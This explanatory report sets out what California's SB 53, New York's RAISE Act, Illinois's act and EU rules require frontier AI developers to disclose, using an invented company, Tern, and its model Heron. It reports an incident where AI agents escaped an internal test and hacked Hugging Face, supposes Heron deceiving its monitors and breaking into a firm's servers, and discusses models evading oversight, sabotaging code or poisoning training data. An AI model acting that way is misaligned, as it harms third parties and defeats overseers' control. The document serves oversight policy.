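# Mandatory Public Reporting of Frontier AI Deployments

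## What is a frontier AI deployment, and what does it mean to report one?

A frontier AI deployment is the use of one of the most powerful general-purpose AI models, either by outsiders or within the company that built it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to report on these models. Together, the laws cover the models a company releases, the models it uses in-house, and some of the problems that arise with either. Some of this information goes on public websites, and much of the rest goes to government offices that keep it confidential.

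### Which models, and which companies

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many different tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations, such as single additions or multiplications. That total includes later rounds of training as well as the original run, according to the statute's text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has therefore built a frontier model, though neither stage alone exceeds the threshold. New York's law repeats California's definition almost word for word in the text from the New York State Senate, and American Legal Blogger reports that Illinois uses the same number.

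The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, for models it treats as posing "systemic risks". A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore above the European threshold and below the American one.

Lawmakers use training computation as a proxy for what a model can do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, finds that models trained with more computation tend to score higher on capability tests. It also warns that the number of models above any fixed threshold will keep growing, so regulators must either handle more models or raise the threshold. By June 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* listed over 30 publicly announced models trained with more than 10^25 operations, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023.

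The US laws probably cover closer to ten companies than a hundred, though this is an estimate. When Epoch AI looked for models above the lower European threshold, it searched exhaustively through the recent releases of only seven developers with enough hardware (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance) and checked others more briefly. The heaviest US duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. California's statute creates no register of covered companies, but it requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify who falls under them. New York will require every large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement with a new state office, which should give the state a list of them.

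### Release, internal deployment and incidents

The US statutes define deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Under this wording, selling access to even one business customer counts. The definition excludes access whose main purpose is developing or testing the model, so lending it to an outside laboratory for safety tests doesn't count. "Release" is a plainer word for this statutory sense, which is narrower than the everyday one, where a company "deploys" a model whenever it puts the model to work.

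Internal deployment is the use of a model for work inside the company that built it, such as writing code or running experiments. It can begin long before the model is released, and can continue even if the model is never released. A company must publish information when it releases a model, but must report on internal deployment mostly through confidential filings.

An incident is an event that can happen to a model in either condition or to one still under test. The law requires only some incidents to be reported. California calls these critical safety incidents and defines them as those that involve death, injury, catastrophic harm or a model's dangerous deception of its own developer. The best-known AI incident of 2026 did not fit this definition. During an internal test that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got onto the internet and hacked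 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's incident reports, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

### Five paths to the public

Information about a model can get out in five ways, and an invented case shows how they differ. Suppose a company called Tern, with $2 billion in revenue, trains a model called Heron well above the 10^26 threshold. In February its engineers start using Heron to write code. In June Tern sells access to customers. In August, during an internal test, some Heron agents break into the servers of a small logistics firm. In September, during routine work, Heron deceives the staff who monitor it, seriously enough to meet California's definition of a critical safety incident.

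The June release requires Tern to publish a transparency report on its website, on or before the day of release, with some basic facts about Heron and summaries of its risk assessments. The report covers one named model, and anyone can read it immediately. However, Tern writes the report itself and may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow.

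The events of February and September lead to confidential filings. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, Tern sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its own use of Heron. It must also report the September deception. The office reviews the incident report, and from January 2027 it must give the Legislature and the Governor a yearly account of such incidents, anonymized and aggregated. A reader of that account might learn that the office reviewed four incidents in a year, but not that one of them involved Heron. The statute requires no such account of the internal-use summaries.

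So she might ask the office for Tern's filings under the California Public Records Act. The office can refuse, because SB 53 exempts both the incident reports and the internal-use reports from that act. New York's law exempts the equivalent documents from the state's freedom-of-information statute.

Nobody was hurt in the August break-in and the damage was small, so Tern owes the state no report. It may still post an account voluntarily. Most details of the Hugging Face hack came out this way, after OpenAI published a report and gave a group of outside investigators access. A voluntary account can be far more detailed than anything the law requires, but the company sets the limits. According to Mission Local, the investigators agreed to look at an 18-day window and not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had handled the aftermath.

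If Tern stays silent, the public will learn of the incident only if someone else discloses it. The logistics firm may find the intruders in its logs and announce it, or an engineer may call a reporter. Mission Local describes a real case in which Reuters tied OpenAI to an earlier, undisclosed incident where agents had hijacked a German website. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, but a report through official channels doesn't inform the public, because it too is exempt from records requests and the Attorney General releases only anonymized totals.

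The five paths differ in who controls the timing and wording, and in the level of detail reported. The transparency report on Heron is a case-level report because it describes a single model. The state's yearly account is an aggregate report, which doesn't show individual cases. The Office of Emergency Services holds case-level information about September, but the public will see it only as part of a total, if at all.

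### What the reports are for

Whether an aggregate report is good enough depends on who reads it. The fullest official discussion of these readers is in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which an expert group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom. The report treats transparency as a means to accountability, but one that is often insufficient without some way to verify what companies disclose.

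According to Bommasani and colleagues, governments use the information to decide what AI to buy, design policy, and aim scarce enforcement resources at the right companies. An enforcement officer needs the details of a case, including commercially sensitive ones. Bommasani and colleagues think companies can share these details with a government at little risk, assuming the government keeps them secure, and this is the main argument for confidential filing.

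Researchers need to know how a company tested its model. They can learn little from a statement that outside experts evaluated it unless they also know how long the experts had, how much access they were given, who paid them, and whether they were free to discuss the results. Businesses that build products on the model can use information about its weak points and existing safeguards to work out what protection to add themselves.

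Other developers also read these reports, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often defeats those of its rivals. They need technical detail before the general public gets it, so that they can fix the flaw first. Published safety practices also let companies compare themselves with one another. Bommasani and colleagues hope this will lead to a "race to the top", on the theory that a company that cuts corners will stand out. This can only work if the reports are similar enough to compare.

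The press and the public mostly want to know which company, which model, when, and who was harmed. Anonymization removes most of this information. The case for informing them goes beyond a general right to know. Bommasani and colleagues argue that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to spot the harm a technology does, while governments have limited resources to look. They conclude that policy should often put public disclosure first.

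Incident reports also exist partly so that an industry can learn from its failures. This purpose favors confidentiality, because people report failures more readily when the report won't be used to embarrass them. The model that Bommasani and colleagues cite is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential program that NASA runs for the US aviation regulator. Anonymized data may be enough for spotting a pattern across many events, but it is close to useless for holding one company to account for one event. The US state laws lean towards learning in their treatment of incidents and towards accountability in their treatment of releases.

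Some scholars doubt the whole approach, and call it "transparency washing" when disclosure replaces substantive change. Bommasani and colleagues accept that disclosure alone does not repair harm, but argue that publication makes accountability much more likely than private filing does, because the press, researchers and governments can all act on what they read. Their argument therefore supports transparency reports more than confidential filings.

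### From SB 1047 to the Illinois act

The present laws grew out of SB 1047, a failed California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The bill went well beyond reporting. According to Mission Local, it would have required frontier companies to determine whether their products could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, submit to annual outside audits, and maintain a kill switch. Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to vet their customers and be able to shut down machines being used to train an advanced model, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom calling the underlying worries "hypothetical". He vetoed the bill in late September 2024.

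In the same month, Newsom asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a group that would advise on workable safeguards. The group published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy on 17 June 2025. The report endorses no bill and takes a "trust but verify" approach, which relies on developers' knowledge of their own technology but ensures that others can check their claims through outside evaluation, whistleblower protections and an incident reporting system.

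The case for this is partly historical. Tobacco and oil companies had research on the dangers of their products that the public and policymakers did not fully see, and independent assessment might have brought it out sooner. (Bommasani and colleagues add that they don't attribute the same motives to AI companies.) The case also rests on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they make public. The average score was 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for the effects of models once in use. Those figures predate the state laws and rely on what developers submitted, but they support the narrow claim that voluntary disclosure had left large gaps.

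Three weeks later Wiener rebuilt another bill, SB 53, around the group's recommendations. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), he said it would turn the companies' existing voluntary commitments into law and apply "only to a small number of well-resourced companies". The Legislature narrowed the bill further over the summer. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, one change removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers, and instead had the state's technology department make yearly recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he presented it in his signing statement as a blueprint for other states.

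SB 53 carries out the "trust" half of the formula more fully than the "verify" half. A large frontier developer must write its own rules for managing catastrophic risk, publish them as a frontier AI framework, and follow them. It must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but the law doesn't require it to involve any. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face hack, though nobody can test that now. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

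New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, before California acted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating an amendment with lawmakers. The amendment reached the legislature on 6 January 2026, and she signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It replaced the original article with one that closely follows California's, down to the legislative findings. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

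Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. He said that Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling, the Springfield Business Journal reported. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California should implement SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) count the second and third states' laws among those that SB 53 inspired. Illinois, however, restored the independent audits that California had dropped. It is the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The act takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits and transparency reports become compulsory a year later.

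## What must developers publish when they release a model?

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires two kinds of public document. Only large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how the company handles catastrophic risk in general. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report about the particular model when releasing a new one. New York and Illinois copied both requirements with small changes, so California's wording matters well beyond the state.

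Both documents center on catastrophic risk, which is a narrower term than it sounds. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

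- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes a model that gives slightly wrong medical advice to a million people, however many it harms, and a model that floods an election with convincing lies. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish anything about how they assess such risks.

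### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects:

1. how it works national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has potentially catastrophic capabilities, and how it assesses models against them
3. the safeguards it applies in response to those assessments
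4. how it reviews the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house
5. its use of third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. when it updates the framework, and how it decides that it has modified a model enough to owe a new transparency report
7. how it protects unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft and tampering
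8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
9. the internal governance that ensures staff follow these processes
10. how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The statute lists the subjects a company must cover but lets the company decide what to say about each. It sets no threshold for dangerous capability and requires no specific safeguards. One company might define a dangerous model as one that can guide someone with an undergraduate biology degree through making a known pathogen. Another might define it as one that its safety committee finds has a potential for severe harm. Both have arguably covered the second subject, but an outsider could only check a model against the first company's definition. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in these frameworks as one of the choices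 California makes as it begins to implement the law.

A company must follow the framework it publishes, so it can face a civil penalty for breaking a promise made there. This gives its lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague, because precise ones are much easier to break.

The sixth subject determines how often a developer must report to the public. A developer must publish a transparency report for a new model and for a "substantially modified version" of an old one, and its own framework describes how it decides which modifications are substantial. Suppose Tern, the invented company from the previous section, spends two months training its model Heron to find flaws in software, then releases the result under the same name. Heron may now be far more dangerous, but if Tern's framework counts only changes to the underlying architecture as substantial, Tern will say that it doesn't have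 to publish a new report.

Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year. When a company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so the public may not learn that a safeguard was removed until up to a month after the decision. The justification is useful to readers comparing the two versions, but they may need to have saved the old one because the statute doesn't require the company to keep it online.

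### The transparency report, item by item

The transparency report has seven items that apply to every frontier developer and four that apply only to large ones. The developer can post it on the day of release and doesn't have to send it to the state first. A company that already publishes a system card can put the required information there.

The list is easier to judge with an example, so here is a minimal report on Heron that would plausibly satisfy each item.

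| SB 53 item | What Tern could publish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | The company's home page | Nothing of importance |
| A way for people to contact the developer | An email address | Whether anyone answers |
| Release date | 9 June | That Tern's own engineers had used Heron since February |
| Languages supported | A list of 40 | Whether the safeguards work equally well in all 40 |
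| Types of output | Text, code and images | Which outside tools Heron can operate |
| Intended uses | "General professional and personal assistance" | Who uses it, and for what |
| General restrictions on use | A copy of the usage policy | How often users break it |
| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments (large developers) | "We tested for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, as our framework requires" | Which tests, and on which version of Heron |
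| Results (large developers) | "Heron did not reach our thresholds" | How close it came |
| Extent of third-party evaluators' involvement (large developers) | "One outside firm ran some of the cyber tests" | The firm's name, its access and its findings |
| Other steps taken under the framework (large developers) | "Our safety committee approved the release" | Whether anyone on the committee objected |

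The first seven items contain almost nothing about safety. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has to publish only those items, even if its model is as capable as any from the largest companies. Such a developer could be a well-funded laboratory that has spent heavily on training but has not yet sold much. It can release a model without disclosing whether it tested the model's ability to help someone make biological weapons.

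The four additional items apply to Tern because it has $2 billion in revenue, and they depend heavily on what Tern put in its framework. A large developer must summarize the assessments it conducted "pursuant to" that document. If Tern committed to three tests in its framework, it must summarize those three. If a team at Tern ran a fourth test on its own initiative and got an alarming result, the items wouldn't clearly require Tern to mention it. Leaving it out might still break a separate rule against materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

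The statute requires developers to publish the "extent" of outside evaluators' involvement, but not the details researchers need to judge an outside evaluation, such as the evaluators' access and who paid them.

The table shows the minimum that developers must publish. System cards from the largest laboratories usually contain much more, but the additional detail is voluntary. SB 53 "encourages" developers to match or exceed the best practice in their industry but expressly doesn't require them to. The quality of these system cards is discussed in the section on voluntary posting.

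### What a developer may black out

A developer may redact its framework or transparency report for reasons such as protecting trade secrets, protecting public safety, or complying with another law. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

Suppose Tern's report includes a section on how Heron performed on questions about making a toxin, and Tern decides that two paragraphs would help an attacker. In the explanatory note that the law requires, Tern might write that it removed two paragraphs of biological test results for reasons of public safety. If that would reveal too much, Tern can make the note vaguer. The statute doesn't require anyone else to approve these decisions, and Tern doesn't have to deposit the full text with the state.

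The word "summaries" probably lets companies withhold more than the redaction rule does. A company must declare its redactions but not what it leaves out of a summary, so a report with no redactions may be less informative than one with several. For example, if Heron could help with seven of the ten steps in making the toxin, and Tern's threshold was eight, Tern can report that Heron stayed below the threshold and omit the details it would otherwise have redacted.

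### How New York and Illinois differ

The transparency report has the same eleven items in California, New York and Illinois. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes New York's act as harmonized with California's. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls the Illinois act "quite similar to the California law" apart from a few additions, chiefly the independent audits.

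| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Transparency report: who publishes | Every frontier developer, with four more items from large ones | Same | Same, but large developers' summaries must be machine-readable |
| Transparency report: when | Before or at release | Same | Same |
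| Framework: who publishes | Large frontier developers | Same, "in detail" | Same |
| Changed framework: when | Within 30 days, with a justification | Same | Same |
| Audit report: who publishes | No duty | No duty | Large frontier developers, within 30 days of receiving it, with redactions |
| Disclosure statement to the state | No duty | Large frontier developers, renewed every two years | Large frontier developers, renewed every year |
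| Public list of large developers | None | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

One system card can therefore serve for all three states, with minor adjustments. When the other two laws take effect, companies that already comply with California's law won't have to publish much more about each model, and most of the new information will be about the companies themselves.

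From 1 January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, office addresses, contact people and owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or who did in the past five years, while a publicly traded one lists only holders of 50% or more. The state office then publishes a list of the companies that have filed, without the contact details.

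Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has almost identical rules. The engrossed bill, the version that passed its first chamber, requires the state's emergency agency to maintain and publish a list of the companies that file.

The lists will name the covered companies, which California doesn't do, but not the covered models. The disclosure statement has no item for a company's models, although both agencies can require further information. The transparency report doesn't have to give the amount of training computation either. If a company releases a model without a report, an outsider can't easily tell whether the company broke the law or the model fell below the 10^26 threshold.

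New York's framework duty requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten subjects, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. The phrase "in detail" might add nothing in practice, but the New York office can adopt rules to implement the act, so it could define what counts as detail. It may also consider new publication requirements, including information about what happened after a critical safety incident. SB 53 gives no California body a comparable power over what developers publish. New York also exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state, along with Empire AI, a research consortium there.

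Illinois requires large developers to provide the four summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", but the act doesn't specify the format. A researcher could compare test results from a dozen models in an afternoon if every company used the same fields. But if each company picks its own, the rule may achieve little, because computers can already open most documents.

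The start date for Illinois's transparency reports is unclear. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) dates the disclosure statements to 2027 and the frameworks and audits to 2028, which matches the act's text. The act's paragraph on transparency reports gives no date, so on its face the duty starts when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The argument for 2028 is that large developers must summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't require until then. That argument doesn't apply to the seven basic items, which don't depend on a framework.

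Illinois also has a clause that could reduce what developers must publish. All three states let a developer comply with a designated federal standard for incident reporting instead of the state's. In California and New York, this satisfies only the duty to report incidents. In Illinois, the developer counts as complying with "this Act" as a whole, to the extent that it meets the federal standard. For the Illinois clause to apply, the federal standard must also require independent audits, but it need not require public transparency reports. A future federal law on incidents and audits might therefore displace Illinois's transparency reports as well, though a court could read the clause more narrowly.

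### What the European Union requires

The EU collects more information than the American states do but makes less of it public. The main exception is training data. Article 53 of the AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. This duty also covers models far below the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. It took effect on 2 August 2025, and models on the market before then have until August 2027.

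Developers must use a European Commission template to describe the kinds of training data they used: public datasets, licensed data, pages scraped from the web, data from users, and synthetic data (text or images produced by other AI models). For scraped pages, most companies must name the 10% of internet domains from which they took the most content. A newspaper can use this to find out whether its site was a major source, but not whether the model trained on a particular article, because the template doesn't require a list of individual works.

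SB 53 does not require developers to cover training data in their transparency reports. A separate California law, summarized at the start of SB 53, requires developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians to post documentation about their training data.

For models above the 10^25 threshold, the most important EU document is the Safety and Security Model Report. It comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory writes the report before it puts the model on the market and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report covers how the company built the model and expects people to use it. It also sets out the risk assessments and safeguards, any independent evaluators' reports, and the company's reasons for believing the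 remaining risk is acceptable.

California requires developers to state the results of their assessments in a transparency report, but not to argue that those results justify the release. The difference matters most when the results are mixed. A company that found a dangerous ability and released the model anyway must explain that decision to the AI Office, while in California it only has to publish a summary of what it found and what steps it took.

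Signatories to the EU's Code promise to publish a summary of the model report only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They don't have to publish one if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model under the Code's criteria. The company makes the first judgment on both points, but the AI Office has the full report and can disagree. A published summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards, but the company may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

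Suppose Tern signs the Code and later releases Heron Mini in Europe and the United States. Heron Mini is slightly weaker than Heron but was still trained with more than 10^26 operations. Tern may well be able to show the AI Office that Heron Mini is no more dangerous than Heron, in which case the Code doesn't require it to publish a summary of the risk assessment. California still requires a transparency report, because Heron Mini is a new frontier model. Tern must post that report on its own website, and the EU requires it to publish a training summary, so readers in Europe and the United States can see both documents.

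### One framework for several laws

Companies have an incentive to write one document for all of these laws, and OpenAI has done so. On 28 May 2026, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to show how its practices fit the new legal requirements. The document serves as OpenAI's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the longer safety framework it maintains under the EU Code. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the law firm Crowell & Moring takes this as a sign that the industry may be settling on the states' standard while the federal government does nothing.

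A large frontier developer in California must publish a framework, and OpenAI has designated this document as its framework. Crowell & Moring also calls the document "voluntary", but that is true only of the decision to write a single document for several laws.

The choice of document has legal consequences because SB 53 requires a company to comply with its frontier AI framework, but not with everything else it has published about safety. OpenAI's new framework applies "relevant parts" of its existing Preparedness Framework, which is its main account of how it handles the most serious risks. OpenAI still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and says it includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A promise that appears only there may therefore not be binding under SB 53, though a misleading statement about it could still be unlawful. Any company can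 divide its promises this way, with one document for regulators and a more ambitious one for everyone else. Readers who want to know what a company must do, rather than what it intends to do, should start with the designated document.

The framework is also the requirement on which the laws agree most. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, identifies an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. It counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, along with the three state acts, as part of that consensus. There is much less agreement on what the public should learn about a particular model.

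### What no frontier AI law yet requires

None of these laws requires a developer to tell the public how many people use a model or in which sectors they use it, so the required documents don't show whether a model is used mostly to write marketing copy or to help run hospitals. The closest item in the American reports is "intended uses", which lists the uses the developer had in mind before selling the model. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish user numbers, but it applies to services, not to the models behind them.

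The laws also do not cover the permissions that customers give to AI agents. A model that drafts emails for a person to check poses different risks from the same model with authority to send them, move money and change code on a live server. SB 53 requires developers to list the types of output a model supports, but both uses might be listed as "text". A developer must also publish its general restrictions on use, but does not have to publish how many accounts it has closed for breaking them or how often its safeguards failed to stop a dangerous request.

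These omissions follow from the timing of transparency reports, which are due on or before the day of release, when a new model has few users and no record of misuse. Information about use only becomes available later, and none of the three states requires developers to publish it. The EU comes a little closer, since signatories must keep their model reports up to date, and those reports describe how people have used the model. But the updates go to the AI Office, and the Code's conditions on publication apply to them too.

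A second report, perhaps six months after release, could cover all four subjects. California would probably need a new statute to require this report. New York may not, because its office can already consider additional publication requirements if it determines they would advance safety and transparency.

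## What must they report about models used inside the company?

Developers can use a model for important work for months before they have to publish anything about it. In the invented case of Tern, engineers start using Heron in February, but Tern doesn't have to publish a transparency report until June. If Tern keeps Heron for itself, it never has to publish one.

Anthropic's staff, for example, used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026). Before opening the model to wide internal use, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend.

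A model used inside an AI company also has opportunities it doesn't get when working for customers. A customer can ask Heron for code, but only Tern can let it work on the system that trains the next Heron. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model could manipulate safety research, slip exploitable flaws into code, or poison the data that trains its successors. Outsiders would struggle to notice this, because they may never see a model that stays in-house. Independent testers often examine a model before its release, and users find faults afterwards, but a model kept in-house may get neither check.

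### California's quarterly summary

SB 53 requires companies to address internal deployment in one public document and one confidential filing. The public document, the frontier AI framework, must cover how the company reviews a model before using it "extensively" in-house, though the statute doesn't define "extensively." The framework must also cover the risk that a model gets around oversight, which the Carnegie Endowment links to growing concern about AI systems evading their controls. Because the framework describes a general procedure, readers can't learn from it what happened when Tern applied that procedure to Heron.

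Large frontier developers must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They file through a secure portal linked from the Cal OES web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The page quotes this requirement, but neither the page nor the statute explains what a summary should contain.

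Tern's spring filing might therefore read: "We assessed whether Heron could evade monitoring while writing code. We judge the risk to be low." This is arguably a summary of an assessment, but an official who read it would not know how many copies of Heron were running, what they had permission to change, or what result would have led Tern to judge the risk high.

Tern must also summarize only "any assessment" it has made, so if it assessed nothing in a given quarter, it has nothing to summarize. It might be breaking its framework, but only if the framework promised an assessment that often. Tern also picks the schedule, which the statute says must be reasonable, but the office doesn't have to approve it.

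Smaller developers don't have to file these summaries. Suppose a laboratory with $200 million in revenue trains a model above the 10^26 threshold and uses it only for its own research. The laboratory would not have to produce a framework, a transparency report or quarterly summaries, so California would hear about the model only if it caused a critical safety incident.

The office must restrict the summaries to staff with "a specific need to know", and they are exempt from the California Public Records Act. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's database also lets the office send incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government. That permission doesn't mention the internal-use summaries, so it is unclear whether legislators can read them.

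### How the summaries became confidential

Earlier drafts of SB 53 required developers to publish these risk assessments. Legislators removed that requirement in the summer of 2025, and the 5 September version required only that developers send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis prepared for the Assembly's vote, lists the change as the last of thirteen recent amendments.

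Three industry groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) still objected that the three-month schedule was unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the filings from the state. They also argued that the governor's own expert group had cautioned against this level of disclosure.

The passage they quoted doesn't support them very well. It recommends care with specific details about concrete vulnerabilities, but it also says that companies can publish general details about risks without undermining security. This is a reason to keep the technical details of an assessment confidential, but a weak reason to keep a general summary from the public, and an even weaker one to keep it from the state.

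Anthropic supported the amended bill. In its letter, the company listed the confidential summaries among the bill's requirements and said those requirements would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's amended act imposes a similar duty. Charnock and colleagues cite one section that requires confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and another that requires the public framework to cover those risks. Both sections will apply from January 2027.

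Illinois probably requires much the same, since its act follows California's closely. If the yearly audits in Illinois cover how a company manages its in-house models, readers in 2028 may learn more from the published audit report than from California's summaries.

The EU requires broader disclosure. Under Measure 7.1 of the Code of Practice, a company that has signed the Code must describe in its model report how it has used the model and expects to use it, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. California's summary covers only assessments of catastrophic risk, so Tern could file one without disclosing that Heron writes half of its training code, but it would have to describe that work in its EU model report.

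But the European description comes later. California could have received a summary in the spring, while the AI Office might learn only in June, when Heron goes on the market, what the model had been doing since February. If Tern never offered Heron in Europe, it might not have to write a model report on it.

### Fifteen questions for developers

Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies which facts about internal deployment a company should disclose. Charnock and colleagues, four researchers at MATS Research in Berkeley, have proposed a list intended for both public documents, such as system cards, and the confidential filings the new laws require.

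They define internal deployment by the work a model does. A model counts if the company uses it for "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that materially shape the company's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. They name six kinds: AI research and development, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, alignment and safety research, and maintaining the core infrastructure for development and deployment.

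Most earlier work defines internal deployment by who has access, and counts only models available exclusively to the company that built them. Heron would then stop being internally deployed on the day Tern starts selling it, even if it keeps writing the same training code. It would still count under the definition by privileged tasks, which seems right, because selling Heron does nothing to reduce the damage it could do to Tern's next model. Charnock and colleagues call models that outsiders can't use "unreleased models". They accept that these pose some distinct problems, such as how hard it is to judge what a thief could do with one.

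SB 53 refers to "internal use" without any condition about exclusive access or the type of task, so Tern must still file summaries after June.

The proposal has fifteen questions in four categories.

| Category | What the developer would answer | What it could delay or keep from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How is the model related to the company's released models? How does it score on a few public tests relevant to automating AI research? What share of the company's internal inference (computation spent on running models) goes to internally deployed ones? How do its abilities differ from those of released models in areas such as hacking? | Its relation to released models, for a short time; detailed computing figures |
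| Usage | What kinds of tasks does it do? Does it usually run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how? | Exactly where in the company's pipelines it works, and how much autonomy it has there |
| Safety mitigations | What safeguards are in place? How has the company stress-tested them? How does the model score on tests of misalignment and of how well people can monitor it? | The workings of particular monitors and classifiers |
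| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid? What policies and reporting channels apply to staff? Which worrying behaviors does it monitor, and how will it respond? How does it review its practices? Who has access? | Which employees have access; details of audits |

The third column is a rough guide. Charnock and colleagues mostly sort information by how specific it is, with a high-level account for the public and the details for regulators or trusted evaluators. For now, they let developers decide which answers to make public, and they call for further work on that question.

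The proposal describes different risks for each category. Figures on capabilities could reveal that a company has started a large training run well before it plans to announce the result. They could also speed up a race. If Tern announced that it had moved a third of its computing power to internal research, its rivals might feel they had to do the same. The proposal would therefore let a company publish an approximate or normalized figure, or give the actual figure only to a regulator or to an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement.

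Answers about usage could show competitors how a company organizes its research, or give them ideas for new uses. They could also embarrass a company whose models run for days with little supervision. Charnock and colleagues admit that confidentiality can't fully solve the second problem, since the regulator may be alarmed too, but argue that a company is better off finding that out before an accident.

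The main worry about reporting safeguards is security. A detailed account of a monitoring system could help a hacker, or the monitored model itself, evade it. General training methods are safer to describe than a monitor that looks for a particular kind of sabotage. Some evidence suggests that sharing the details privately is worthwhile. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which he could hardly have done from a public summary.

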